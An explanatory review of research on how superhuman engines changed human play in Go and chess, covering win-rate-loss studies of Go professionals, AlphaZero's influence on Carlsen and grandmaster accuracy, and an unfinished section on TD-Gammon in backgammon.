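A popular opening isn't necessarily a good one, so researchers used engines to grade professionals' moves and see whether they had improved. In 2021, Shin and colleagues compared Korean professionals who had access to engines with others who were serving in the army. Choi and colleagues examined games from 2015 to 2019. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim and colleagues, covers the longest period, from 1950 to 2021. All three studies found that professionals' early moves improved clearly after strong programs became public. The two that also examined later stages of the game found much smaller gains there, or none.

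### Grading a single move

All three studies use win-rate loss, the difference between a player's chance of winning after the engine's best move and after the move the player made. If an engine gives Black a 60% chance of winning after its preferred move but 40% after the move Black chose, Black's move has a win-rate loss of 20 percentage points. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo calls a drop from 60% to 40% an error and a drop from 80% to 20% a critical mistake.

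The researchers express this loss in different ways.

| Study | Engine | Measure | Score for Black's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2021 | Leela Zero | Human-AI Gap: the win-rate loss itself | 20 |
| Choi and colleagues | Leela Zero | Move Quality: the loss with a minus sign | −20 |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | KataGo | Decision Quality Index: 100 minus the loss | 80 |

Choi and colleagues then average the score over the 15 moves that each player makes among the first 30 of a game:

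$$\text{Move Quality} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{n=1}^{15}\left(p_n^{\text{player}} - p_n^{\text{engine}}\right)$$

Here $p_n^{\text{player}}$ is the chance of winning after the player's $n$th move, and $p_n^{\text{engine}}$ is the chance after the engine's choice in the same position. If Black matched the engine on the other 14 moves, the average would be −20/15, or about −1.33. Black would get the same average by losing about 1.33 percentage points on every move, so the average doesn't show whether Black made one blunder or a string of slightly inferior moves.

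### Seventy years of professional games

For the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues graded 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 of each game. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, about 58 billion in all. The researchers took each player's median score for each year and estimated how the scores changed over time, adjusting for which players were active.

The resulting line is almost flat from 1950 to 2016 and then climbs steeply. The researchers had expected more progress before 2016. For the first ten moves, they noticed a slight rise and fall in the 1980s, and they suggest players may have found better openings and then dropped them without realising how good they were.

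The professionals of 2015 may have been better than those of 1950 even though the line is flat. Because the researchers adjusted for the players, the line mostly follows changes in the same people's scores. It would stay flat if each generation started out a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level. The adjustment also makes the rise after 2016 more convincing, because a new group of stronger players replacing an older group could not by itself have produced it.

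Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game diverged from every earlier game in their database. The novel move is the first move that makes the whole sequence of play different from all of those games. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose novel move is move 10 scores 50. The index normally falls over the years, because the database keeps growing and games take longer to diverge from it, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

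Choi and colleagues reported in 2025 that professionals' corner sequences became more alike. This is compatible with a rising Novelty Index for the whole board, because players can combine the same few corner sequences in new ways and in a new order. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) used a coarser measure on 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. Beheim's measures concentrate on the very start of the game, including its first two moves, so an invasion at move 6 would not affect them. Beheim accepts that players have become more skilled and more willing to experiment.

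### Did novelty make the moves better?

Shin and colleagues plotted yearly changes but didn't list average scores before and after 2016, so the clearest numbers come from their regression linking novelty with quality. The table below gives averages in percentage points relative to the average for ordinary moves before superhuman programs arrived, which is set to zero.

| Type of move | Before | After | Improvement |
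|---|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Every other move | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Before AI, novel moves were usually worse than known ones. The regression shows that they then improved more than known moves and nearly caught up, scoring about 0.09 points lower. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to decision quality than known ones did, which could be misread as saying that novel moves had become better than known ones.

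Some of the "other" moves are also unfamiliar, because this definition counts only one novel move per game and every position after it is also new to the record. With 60 moves per game, about one move in 60 is novel, so novel moves account for only about 3% of the total improvement, even though they improved by 1.11 points.

If novelty raised the quality of play, as the paper's title suggests, it must have done so mainly through its effect on other moves. An early new move might lead to positions that players handle better, or a player willing to try a new move might also be more willing to abandon bad habits. The regression cannot test either idea. Alternatively, players might have learned from the engines that certain moves were good, and those moves happened to be new. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved the quality of play by increasing novelty.

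### Who improved, and at what stage of the game

Choi and colleagues analyzed 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals. Before Leela's neural-network version appeared in February 2017, the average move lowered the player's win rate by 2.47 percentage points. That loss then fell by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Over a player's 15 moves, the total loss went from about 37 points to about 26. A player's chance of winning didn't usually drop by that much, because the opponent's moves also lost points.

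The improvement came gradually. The researchers estimate that it was only about 0.22 points in the first full quarter after the release but later reached as much as 1.3 points. A gradual rise would be expected if professionals were learning from the programs, since they had to install them, come to trust them and work through many positions.

Choi and colleagues published the final version of their paper in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2025. It has the same main figures as their October 2023 working paper, but they moved the comparison between countries to an appendix, so the country figures below come from the working paper.

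| Comparison | Result for the first 30 moves |
|---|---|
| Age | Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players |
| Country | Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players |
| Skill | The weakest players cut their losses by up to 49.3%, and the top tenth by up to 44.8% |

The improvement was largest in games between two younger players and smallest in games between two older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger professionals trusted the programs more and found them easier to use.

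Weaker players had more to gain, since they were losing more per move to begin with. This would explain the skill figures even though the strongest professionals adopted the most popular new openings more often than the weakest did. Lee Sedol's view that the gap at the top has widened is about overall strength, which depends on much more than the first 30 moves.

Players also made fewer large mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's chance of winning was at least 10 percentage points lower than after the same player's previous move. Such errors were rare in the opening, at about one per player in every eight games over the whole period, and they became 33.7% less frequent. The largest single drop in a game shrank by 21.9%. The count misses some mistakes because it includes the effect of the opponent's move. If the opponent's move raises the player's chance by 5 points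 and the player's next move lowers it by 12, the net drop is only 7 points, so the mistake isn't counted.

Most of the benefit came early in the game. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. These figures imply an extra improvement of about 0.02 points per move in moves 31 to 180, a tenth of that in the opening. This is approximate because it assumes that every game lasted at least 180 moves.

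Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty. When the board is nearly empty, players can't work out the consequences of their moves and must rely on convention, so they have more to learn from an engine. Later, with more stones on the board, they can work out more for themselves. But the pattern would also appear if players were mainly memorising openings.

### Whether the programs caused it

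The improvement that began when strong engines became public could have another cause. Professionals may have trained harder after AlphaGo's victory, or become more willing to question conventional moves. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clean control group, because professionals of every age and country could use the programs and there are no records of who did.

The comparisons by age and country are meant to address this problem. Before Leela, younger and older players had followed similar trends, as had players from the three countries, so the later differences are less likely to be a continuation of an existing trend. If older players were also learning from engines, the gap between the age groups understates the engines' effect.

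One weakness of the country comparison is its measure of exposure to AI. To show that Japan had less exposure, Choi and colleagues used Google searches for AlphaGo, which gave China a score of 100, South Korea 92 and Japan 4. Mainland China blocks Google, so the Chinese figure reflects an unusual minority of internet users. An expert they interviewed gave better support, saying that many Japanese players regard Go as an art and were reluctant to use the programs.

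The researchers also found no improvement in professional play after an earlier program, Crazy Stone, was released in 2015. Its rating was just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best human players, so professionals had little to learn from it. The result suggests that practising against just any program was not enough, but it doesn't rule out other causes of improvement that began in 2016 or 2017.

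Military service allows a stronger comparison. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Shin and colleagues (2021) explain that players in the army usually had to stay on base, had no powerful computer and could enter at most one tournament a month. They graded about 1.36 million moves from January 2014 to March 2020 and used the match results of 357 Korean professionals. They compared players who were free to use engines with those whose service had kept them from engines for at least six months.

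For each group separately, they estimated

$$\Delta_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\Delta_{it}$ is player $i$'s average win-rate loss in month $t$, over their first 50 moves of each game. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for the player's usual level, $\tau_t$ is the change shared by the whole group that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. After Leela Zero's release in October 2017, the monthly effects clearly fell for players with access but stayed roughly flat for players in the army, with only one month differing significantly from the baseline.

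*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's influence on elite players, takes this as evidence that AI drove the improvement, and the comparison rules out some other explanations. If scores had risen only because the style of the late 2010s happened to match the engine's standards, soldiers' scores should have risen too. Lack of practice can't easily explain the difference either, because soldiers had also lacked practice before 2017.

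But soldiers were cut off from engines and also had less contact with colleagues who could pass on what they had learned from them. The comparison therefore shows the value of access to the new knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge players got directly from a program. The army group was also so small that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't by itself prove that the groups differ, although Shin and colleagues say that a direct comparison confirmed their result.

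Cheating could also explain better moves, since all three studies assume that players had no help during a game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper based on the same 1.3 million Korean moves, also applied its measure to a match between professionals in which one side had cheated by using AI. But isolated cases could not produce a rise across tens of thousands of games.

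### AlphaGo's games and public engines

The 2021 study also separates the effect of seeing a program's moves from the effect of being able to query the program. Professionals' win-rate loss hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and Leela Zero's release in October 2017, then dropped markedly. Shin and colleagues conclude that players needed to see the program's reasoning, by which they mean the information an engine displays alongside its preferred move.

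A simpler explanation is that players may have learned more from Leela Zero than from AlphaGo's published games just because they could look up more moves, even if they ignored its predicted continuations. The study can't separate the benefit of looking up more moves from that of seeing the continuations, because players gained both at once.

The dates also make the contrast look sharper than it was. Leela's neural-network version was available for the last eight of the 19 months that Shin and colleagues label "after AlphaGo". Choi and colleagues found only a small improvement in the first months after its release, which would barely show in an average over the whole period. Professionals had also started copying the early 3-3 invasion from AlphaGo's games by spring 2017, so published games clearly influenced what they played, but one new idea may not have affected enough moves to lower the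 average loss by much.

One exception is Fan Hui, whose world ranking rose sharply after AlphaGo beat him in 2015, according to a *Wired* report cited by Scientific American. Unlike other professionals at the time, Fan had been able to play against the program for months.

### The engine as judge

Part of the measured improvement could be players learning to agree with the engines that graded their moves, because players also trained with those engines. Choi and colleagues graded games with Leela Zero, and they note that South Korea's national team trained with it. A player who copies the engine's first choice gets a win-rate loss of zero, whether or not the move is best.

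This hardly matters for large mistakes. The engines beat every professional in even games, so an engine that rates one move 20 points below another is very probably right. Smaller differences are less certain, because two strong engines can easily disagree by a point or so about a quiet opening move, and the average loss in the opening was only 2.47 points to begin with. All three studies used engines trained by roughly AlphaGo Zero's method, so the agreement between the studies isn't fully independent confirmation.

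Some evidence suggests that engcine ratings measure more than similarity to the engines' own play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that over 300 years of games, people's moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The agreement rose steeply after 2017, but most of the games took place long before anyone could have copied such a program, so players were apparently approaching some of the same moves through their own trial and error. Choi and colleagues also graded their games with a May 2020 version of Leela Zero, which was newer than anything the players could have studied. If the players had copied an older version's mistakes, the newer one should have given those moves lower grades.

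Match results provide a check that doesn't rely on an engine. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. But the younger group would probably have gained ground anyway as its members matured and the older players aged. Holding other factors constant, Choi and colleagues estimate the increase at 2.4 percentage points. They attribute 18.9% of that increase to better opening moves, so playing more like the engine seems to help players win but explains only a small part of the younger group's success.

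### Memorising or understanding

Shin and colleagues (2023) used the five tests below to check whether players' memory of engine moves could explain all of the improvement. The rise in quality or novelty remained in each test, but memory could still have played some part.

| Test | Result | How memory could still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all moves that match KataGo's first choice | The remaining moves still improved | Players may have memorised KataGo's second choice, or another engine's first |
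| Look at moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has left the record | Quality still improved | One corner can be familiar even when the whole board is new |
| Look at replies to an opponent who has just departed from KataGo's choice | The replies still improved | Players also study replies to common departures |
| Consider only novel moves that differ from KataGo's choice | Players still left the record earlier | Players may have got these moves from another engine |
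| Add 600,000 moves from AI games to the record before 2016 | Novelty still rose | Players could have studied many other AI games |

In the first test, about 40% of the moves in the database matched KataGo's first choice. That share covers all 71 years, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from copying.

The second test is better at ruling out that players were repeating entire games from memory, because by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any game in the historical record. But professionals usually memorise sequences for a corner or a side rather than entire games, and they can use these sequences on a board they have never seen before. The shortened 3-3 invasion, for example, could improve a player's score at move 30 of a new game even if the player didn't know why it leaves out the last four moves.

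Together, the tests make it very unlikely that professionals were only playing long sequences from memory. But they don't show whether a player understood a local pattern or had memorised it, or whether the player chose it because it suited the rest of the board. To find out, researchers would need to know which patterns each player had studied, or give players unfamiliar positions in which a memorised pattern leads to a bad move.

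One of Choi and colleagues' results fits well with the idea that players were copying the engine. The rate at which younger players matched the engine's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than it did for older players. For matching any of the engine's top three choices, the difference was only 2.5 points. Compared with older players, younger ones therefore shifted slightly from the engine's second and third choices toward its first. The researchers see this as evidence that players were learning from AI, since people tend to study the best move. It also suggests that some were learning which move the engine ranked first, even where the alternatives may have been nearly as good.

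Evidence from later in the game is mixed. In the 2021 study, Korean professionals improved on average up to their 50th move, or about the 100th of the game, since Shin and colleagues counted each player's moves separately. Whole positions stop recurring well before then, so this is some of the best evidence that players could apply what they had learned. But they showed no visible improvement from their 51st to their 140th moves. Win-rate loss was highest between the 31st and 60th moves, so players had plenty of room to improve in the middle of the game. Shin and colleagues suspect that these positions are too complicated, and vary too much between games, for players to learn much from an engine.

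The lack of improvement there might be partly an effect of the measure. A mistake lowers the win probability most when a game is close, and much less when one side is already winning. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games should still be close when the middle game begins. Mistakes that lose the same amount of territory as before would then lower the win probability more, which could hide some progress. Measuring mistakes with KataGo's score estimates would avoid much of this problem.

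Professionals now spend less time on the opening and, in a subset of games for which Choi and colleagues had timings, more on moves 60 to 120. The extra time should help them there, so better play in the middle game would not necessarily mean that they understood those positions better.

### Weak professionals and old champions

Readers of Henrik Karlsson's essay on Go after AlphaGo argued over whether even weak professionals now surpass the champions of the past. This is plausible for the opening. In Choi and colleagues' data, 1,000 places in the world ranking correspond to a difference of about 0.85 points of win-rate loss per move over the first 30 moves. After 2017, professionals eventually improved by as much as 1.3 points. A professional near the bottom of the ranking in 2019 could therefore have played those moves about 0.45 points better, on average, than a champion did in 2015.

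Over 15 moves, that adds up to roughly 7 percentage points. If the two players started level, the weaker professional would have about a 57% chance of winning after the opening, by the engine's estimate. That is a small lead against a champion, and most of the game would remain, since professional games in the 2021 study lasted 216 moves on average. The Korean players had not visibly improved in the middle game, where a champion would have the best chance to catch up. The 57% figure also applies only if both sides continue at the engine's level, so the real chance would be lower against a much stronger human opponent.

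This comparison covers champions from just before AlphaGo. Champions of the 1950s or 1980s are harder to compare, because the flat line in the 2023 study mostly reflects changes within players' careers and could hide differences between generations. World rankings don't help much either, since they compare players with their contemporaries.

The answer also depends on whether the old champion can prepare. Ke Jie, already a world champion, began playing the early 3-3 invasion within months of AlphaGo's online games. A champion from 2015 who could adapt as quickly would soon remove most of the weaker player's advantage.

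## AlphaZero's influence on grandmaster chess

When AlphaZero's first chess games were published in December 2017, players already had engines that no human could beat, so the new program interested them mainly because of how it won. *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) describes games in which AlphaZero gave up pawns and even pieces for a long-term initiative, the ability to keep creating problems for the opponent. Most experts would have thought this impossible against the engine Stockfish. Nielsen led the analysis team of Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, and by 2019 Carlsen was using some of the same ideas.

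### Rook's pawns, sacrifices and active pieces

The best-known idea is to push the rook's pawn, usually White's h-pawn, to h6. It works best when Black has castled kingside, with the king on g8 and a bishop in front of it on g7. A pawn on h6 attacks the bishop and prevents the king from moving to g7. It also stops Black's h7 pawn from advancing, which can leave that pawn weak in the endgame, when few pieces remain.

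In *A model Grunfeld for White*, Sadler (2021) calls the first step, h4, a way to start an attack with little downside. Black can stop the pawn with h5, but this weakens g5. Black can also play h6, planning to answer White's h5 with g5, but White's bishop may then attack the pawn on h6. Otherwise Black has to let White's pawn reach h5 or h6.

Players have always sacrificed material for a quick attack, but AlphaZero often sacrificed it for benefits that came much later. In one game against Stockfish, it gave up a pawn in the opening and let a black pawn reach c3, where no white pawn could stop it. AlphaZero then spent about fifteen moves improving the position of its pieces before breaking through on move 35.

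AlphaZero also tended to value active pieces over extra material, and it wanted even its king to be active. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan counted the squares available to each king and found that AlphaZero gave its own king more room than traditional engines did. The count means little late in the game, when the winning side's king usually has more freedom anyway, but Nielsen notes that AlphaZero showed the same preference in the opening.

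Human players had used similar ideas before AlphaZero. Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster who was among the world's best in the 1960s, was known for pushing rook's pawns. Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, often sacrificed material for activity. *Alpha Zero*, an online introduction to the program, quotes Kasparov as delighted by AlphaZero's "very dynamic style, much like my own".

According to Doknjas's *The AI Revolution in Chess*, older engines often overrated extra material when the other side had lasting pressure but no immediate way to break through. In Moscow in 2019, Alexander Grischuk let Hikaru Nakamura keep an extra pawn in a line that older engines rated as good for Black. Grischuk made a quiet king move, slowly gained space, pushed the h-pawn to h6 and won. A player who had checked such a plan with an engine in 2016 might well have given it up, so AlphaZero and its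 successors partly restored ideas that earlier engines had led players to distrust.

AlphaZero did not sacrifice material just for the sake of it. As Black, it favored the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess. Nielsen thinks it chose whatever worked best. He says the first ten games did a lot to create its aggressive reputation, although the later ones also supported it.

### Two games with the h-pawn

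In the Grünfeld Defence, Black lets White build a broad pawn center and then attacks it, largely with a bishop on g7. The bishop also protects Black's king, so White's h-pawn has a natural target. Stockfish doesn't choose the Grünfeld unless forced to, so AlphaZero played test games from a set position for Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer*. One of them began with the moves below, where N is a knight, B a bishop, R a rook, K a king, x a capture, + a check and 0-0 castling kingside.

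| Moves | AlphaZero (White) | Black | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | d4, c4, Nc3, cxd5, Nf3, e4, bxc3 | Nf6, g6, d5, Nxd5, Bg7, Nxc3, c5 | White takes the center, and Black attacks it |
| 8–13 | Be3, Qd2, Rb1, Rc1, cxd4, Kxd2 | Qa5, Nc6, a6, cxd4, Qxd2+, e6 | The players exchange queens |
| 14–16 | Bd3, e5, Rb1 | Bd7, 0-0, b5 | White's pawn on e5 blocks the g7 bishop |
| 17–19 | h4, h5, h6 | Ne7, Bc6 | White's h-pawn attacks the bishop |

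The bishop's only safe retreat is h8. Once it goes there, Black's king has no legal move, because Black's own pieces and pawns occupy f7, f8, h7 and h8, and White's pawn covers g7. With the queens gone, White was unlikely to give checkmate soon. But kings usually become active in the endgame, and Black's was stuck in the corner with a bishop that could hardly move. AlphaZero won, though Black may have started at a disadvantage, since Stockfish avoids this opening when it can.

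Carlsen used the same idea against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov at the Norway Chess tournament in Stavanger in June 2019.

| Moves | Carlsen (White) | Mamedyarov (Black) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | d4, c4, Nc3, cxd5, e4, bxc3 | Nf6, g6, d5, Nxd5, Nxc3, Bg7 | The usual Grünfeld center |
| 7–10 | Be3, Rc1, Nf3, Be2 | c5, 0-0, Nd7, Qa5 | Black's queen attacks the pawn on a2 |
| 11–12 | 0-0, Nd2 | Qxa2, Qa5 | White gives up the a-pawn |
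| 13–16 | h4, h5, h6, e5 | b5, Bb7, Bh8 | White shuts in the bishop and king |

Black is a pawn up and faces no immediate threat, but the king again can't move. The natural way to free Black's position is to challenge the e5 pawn by pushing the f-pawn to f6, but this opens the diagonal from a2 to g8, and the king has nowhere to go if White gives check along it. White, meanwhile, can build an attack slowly, starting with f4. Nielsen, a member of Carlsen's team, considers Black strategically lost, a strong verdict given that Mamedyarov held a draw after 46 moves. Carlsen had beaten Grischuk with the same opening earlier in the tournament.

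Carlsen was applying the idea from AlphaZero's game to a different position, although he may have worked this out at home with an engine. The queens were still on the board, he was a pawn down, and he had castled kingside, so the pawn he pushed had been protecting his own king.

Two months earlier, in Shamkir, Mamedyarov had been Black against Carlsen and could have pushed his own h-pawn to h3. He played more traditionally and drew. Nielsen says the position got no attention in the live commentary or the press conference. He believes AlphaZero would probably have pushed the pawn. Stockfish rated the move poorly at first but then rated it as equal, like several other moves.

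### From ten games to an engine at home

The first ten games appeared during the London Chess Classic, and Nielsen recalls that players kept preparing with Stockfish because they had no alternative. They also searched DeepMind's paper for clues. According to the paper, AlphaZero had won 27 of 50 games as White in the main line of the Spanish, then Carlsen's main opening. But the paper showed only the first seven moves, so players couldn't see how AlphaZero had won.

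DeepMind published about 200 more games in December 2018, after Carlsen had finished defending his title against Fabiano Caruana. Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer* followed in January 2019. They had access to the DeepMind team and to many unpublished games, and the team helped them run experiments to test their hypotheses about why AlphaZero played as it did. They presented the book at the Wijk aan Zee tournament, where many of the world's best players had gathered.

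DeepMind's web page *AlphaZero* includes a comment that the program could be "a powerful teaching tool for the whole community". Players never got to use AlphaZero themselves, but they had Leela Chess Zero, launched in early 2018. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish by 53.5 points to 46.5 in the final of a leading engine championship, according to the University of Oslo's *AlphaZero the new chess king* (2019). By then, a player who used AlphaZero's ideas could have learned them from the published games, the book or Leela. Stockfish added its own neural network in 2020.

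### Carlsen's change of style

The Spectator's *Déjà vu* (May 2019) suggested that Carlsen had learned from AlphaZero's games. Carlsen confirmed this the next month, after securing first place at Norway Chess, saying that he had become "a very different player in terms of style" (Doggers, 2019, *Carlsen Wins 2019 Norway Chess With Round To Spare*). He credited two "heroes", AlphaZero and Daniil Dubov, a grandmaster who had helped him prepare for the 2018 championship match and had many ideas for sacrifices in the opening.

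Carlsen also attributed his good form to ideas from his match preparation, which he was still using in almost every game, and to a strong desire to regain his position in the rankings after playing badly for most of 2017 and 2018. Doknjas describes one of those ideas, a pawn sacrifice for quick development that Carlsen used in 2019 to beat Ding Liren in a classical (slow) game for the first time. Carlsen's team had prepared it for the 2018 match, before DeepMind released the 200 games. Leela or the first ten games could have influenced that preparation, but *Game Changer* could not have.

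Carlsen went 125 classical games without losing between July 2018 and October 2020, winning 42 and drawing 83. The streak isn't good evidence of AlphaZero's effect, because it began five months before most of AlphaZero's published games came out. An unbeaten run also depends on solid defence, which isn't what Carlsen said he had learned from AlphaZero.

### Measuring the influence

Other players also began advancing the h-pawn. Doknjas reports that use of the advance against the Grünfeld rose sharply from 2019, as neural-network engines spread among top players. But grandmasters also copy successful rivals, so some may have been following Carlsen. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on creative play by AlphaZero, states that the program influenced professionals' style and cites *AlphaZero Ideas*, a 2022 work by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta.

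Adopting an idea doesn't necessarily make a player better. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for improvement in 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021. The moves came from the games of each year's top 20 players, top 20 under age 20 and top 20 over age 65. Their opponents played about half of the moves.

Bilalić and colleagues graded the moves with Stockfish 16. Engines usually measure a mistake in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A loss of 200 centipawns is a blunder in a level position but hardly matters when one side is already winning easily. The main measure was therefore accuracy, a percentage that accounts for this difference. A player who always chose the engine's top-ranked move would score 100%. The researchers then looked for change points, where the level or trend of play shifted abruptly.

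| Group | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 20 | Rose from the mid-1990s, levelled off in the early 2010s and fell at the end, with no significant change point |
| Top 20 under 20 | Jumped around 1999, then kept rising until the early 2010s and fell later |
| Top 20 over 65 | Jumped in the mid-2010s, before the new engines arrived |

The older players' jump may come from better data, because the data include few of their games from the early years. For the top 20, accuracy closely followed the strength of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. But any two things that rise over several decades will be correlated, so this doesn't show that engines caused the improvement.

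Carlsen's accuracy peaked around 2012 and 2013. His play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but below that peak, so the change of style he described brought no visible gain.

The paper's introduction states that the best players improved markedly in the late 2010s, but its results contradict this. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) had reported such an improvement in a smaller set of 2.8 million moves, and the introduction may be left over from that earlier analysis.

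The lack of improvement is more surprising because the study judged moves with Stockfish 16, which uses a neural network and so should share many of the newer engines' preferences and reward players who had learned them. But the study ends in 2021, little more than a year after Stockfish added its network, and a search for sudden changes can miss slow progress. Both the top players and the juniors also played worse in 2020 and 2021. The researchers suggest that shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic may have contributed, and either could have hidden a small gain.

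### New style, same accuracy

A player can change style without affecting accuracy by choosing differently between moves that an engine rates equally. In Zagreb in 2019, Carlsen reached a position against Levon Aronian in which White had always castled kingside. He castled queenside instead, giving his king four free squares, while Aronian's had two. Nielsen says it would be bold to call this better than the usual move, but it led to a far more complex game.

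Players also make more mistakes in more complex games. The invented figures below show how a player could improve in every kind of position and still appear to get worse.

| | Average loss in quiet positions | Average loss in complicated positions | Share of complicated positions | Overall average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 centipawns | 20 centipawns | 20% | 12 centipawns |
| After | 9 centipawns | 18 centipawns | 50% | 13.5 centipawns |

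Complicated positions can still be worth seeking if opponents handle them even worse. Later in 2019, Carlsen played an opening from one of AlphaZero's games against Maxim Matlakov. According to Nielsen's analysis, Carlsen had the right plan on move 21 but carried it out wrongly, and Matlakov's position was objectively fine soon afterwards. Matlakov, short of time, then made a serious mistake on move 26. Carlsen missed the strongest reply but still won. An engine would rate these moves by both players as mistakes, but Carlsen had got the practical chances he wanted.

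Bilalić and colleagues also left out each player's first ten moves, because these are usually well-known theory at this level. The study therefore covers much of the new opening play but not all of it. It excludes Carlsen's push of the h-pawn against Matlakov on move 9, but includes moves like the h-pawn's advance against Mamedyarov, which began on move 13.

### Ratings and draws

Players' ratings can't settle whether everyone improved. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, explain why. The Elo system predicts player $i$'s score against player $j$ from the difference between their ratings, $R_i$ and $R_j$:

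$$q = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Ratings go up when players score more than predicted and down when they score less. If everyone improves equally, the predictions remain correct and nobody's rating changes.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove therefore looked at draws, which are more common between stronger players. In 3.9 million classical games, the draw rate rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% between September 2021 and November 2023. It rose by about the same amount when the same two players met with the same colors, so a change in who was playing can't explain it. Judging by draws, players rated 2,000 after the pandemic resembled earlier players rated 2,144, and those rated 1,700 resembled earlier players rated 1,906.

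The apparent gain shrinks from 206 points to 144 as the rating rises by 300. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear at a rating of around 2,700, and the world's top 20 are rated higher than that. This is a long extrapolation from games played mostly by much weaker players, but it fits with the lack of improvement that Bilalić and colleagues found among top players.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that the neural-network version of Stockfish, released in September 2020, raised the level of play. But they had no data on moves or engine use, and the release came during the pandemic, when players may also have studied more or changed how they trained. Older engines were already far stronger than a player rated 1,700, so it isn't obvious why a better one would have helped such players so much. Draws also became more common, which one would not expect if the main change had been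 that players took more risks.

### Why Go players gained more

Professional Go players' early moves improved markedly within a few years of getting strong engines, but the best chess players showed no similar jump after AlphaZero. The most likely reason is that chess players had been learning from strong engines for much longer. Go professionals had almost nothing to learn from programs until superhuman ones arrived. In chess, the best publicly available engine had caught up with the top humans by about 2006, and the top engines were already about 200 Elo points ahead of the best human player before AlphaZero.

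Chess computers were helping weaker players even earlier. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that players improved as these machines spread, because they could practise without a human partner. Bilalić and colleagues add that the benefit went to players who were weaker than the computers. Top players would then have benefited only once engines caught up with them, and their accuracy did rise during those years. However, the internet and large game databases became available in the same period and may also have contributed, and no chess study has a comparison like the one with Korean Go players in the army.

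Bilalić and colleagues also point out that Go is more complex, so even its best players may have had more left to learn. Some top chess players already averaged 97% accuracy over a year, which left little room to improve. The Go studies also covered a much wider range of professionals, including many with more to gain than a top-20 chess player.

Part of the contrast between Go and chess comes from which moves the researchers graded. Go players improved most in the opening, while the chess study excluded each player's first ten moves. Including those moves might show some improvement in chess, but probably not much, since top players had been checking their openings with strong engines for years before AlphaZero.

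## Backgammon, shogi and poker

Backgammon players started learning from a self-trained program about 25 years before Go players did. Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s, and by the middle of the decade many experts had changed how they played several opening rolls.

### Slotting and splitting in backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll two dice to move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all 15 checkers off the end wins. Two or more checkers on a point hold it, so the opponent can't land there. A lone checker is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it hits it and sends it back to the start. A win before the loser has taken off any checkers is called a gammon and counts double. A rarer, more lopsided win, called a backgammon, counts triple.

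Each player numbers the points from their own end. At the start, a player has five checkers on the 6-point, three on the 8-point, five on the 13-point and two at the far end, on the 24-point. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players normally use the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13-point, and the hard part is deciding how to play the 1.

Slotting means moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point, the most valuable point to hold early on. If the opponent doesn't hit this lone checker, the player can usually bring up a second one next turn to hold the point. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, and it then loses 20 steps. Splitting means moving one of the two far checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point, which gains less but risks very little.

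Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, writes that almost all experts had chosen slotting for 30 years, but the period was probably shorter. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that players had split with a 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s, when a new generation made slotting fashionable. TD-Gammon therefore favored the older play over the one that experts of its day used.

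### How TD-Gammon learned, and how strong it was

TD-Gammon used a neural network to forecast the result from any position. It scored every legal move and played the one with the best forecast. While it played against itself, it adjusted the network's weights $w$ after each move:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

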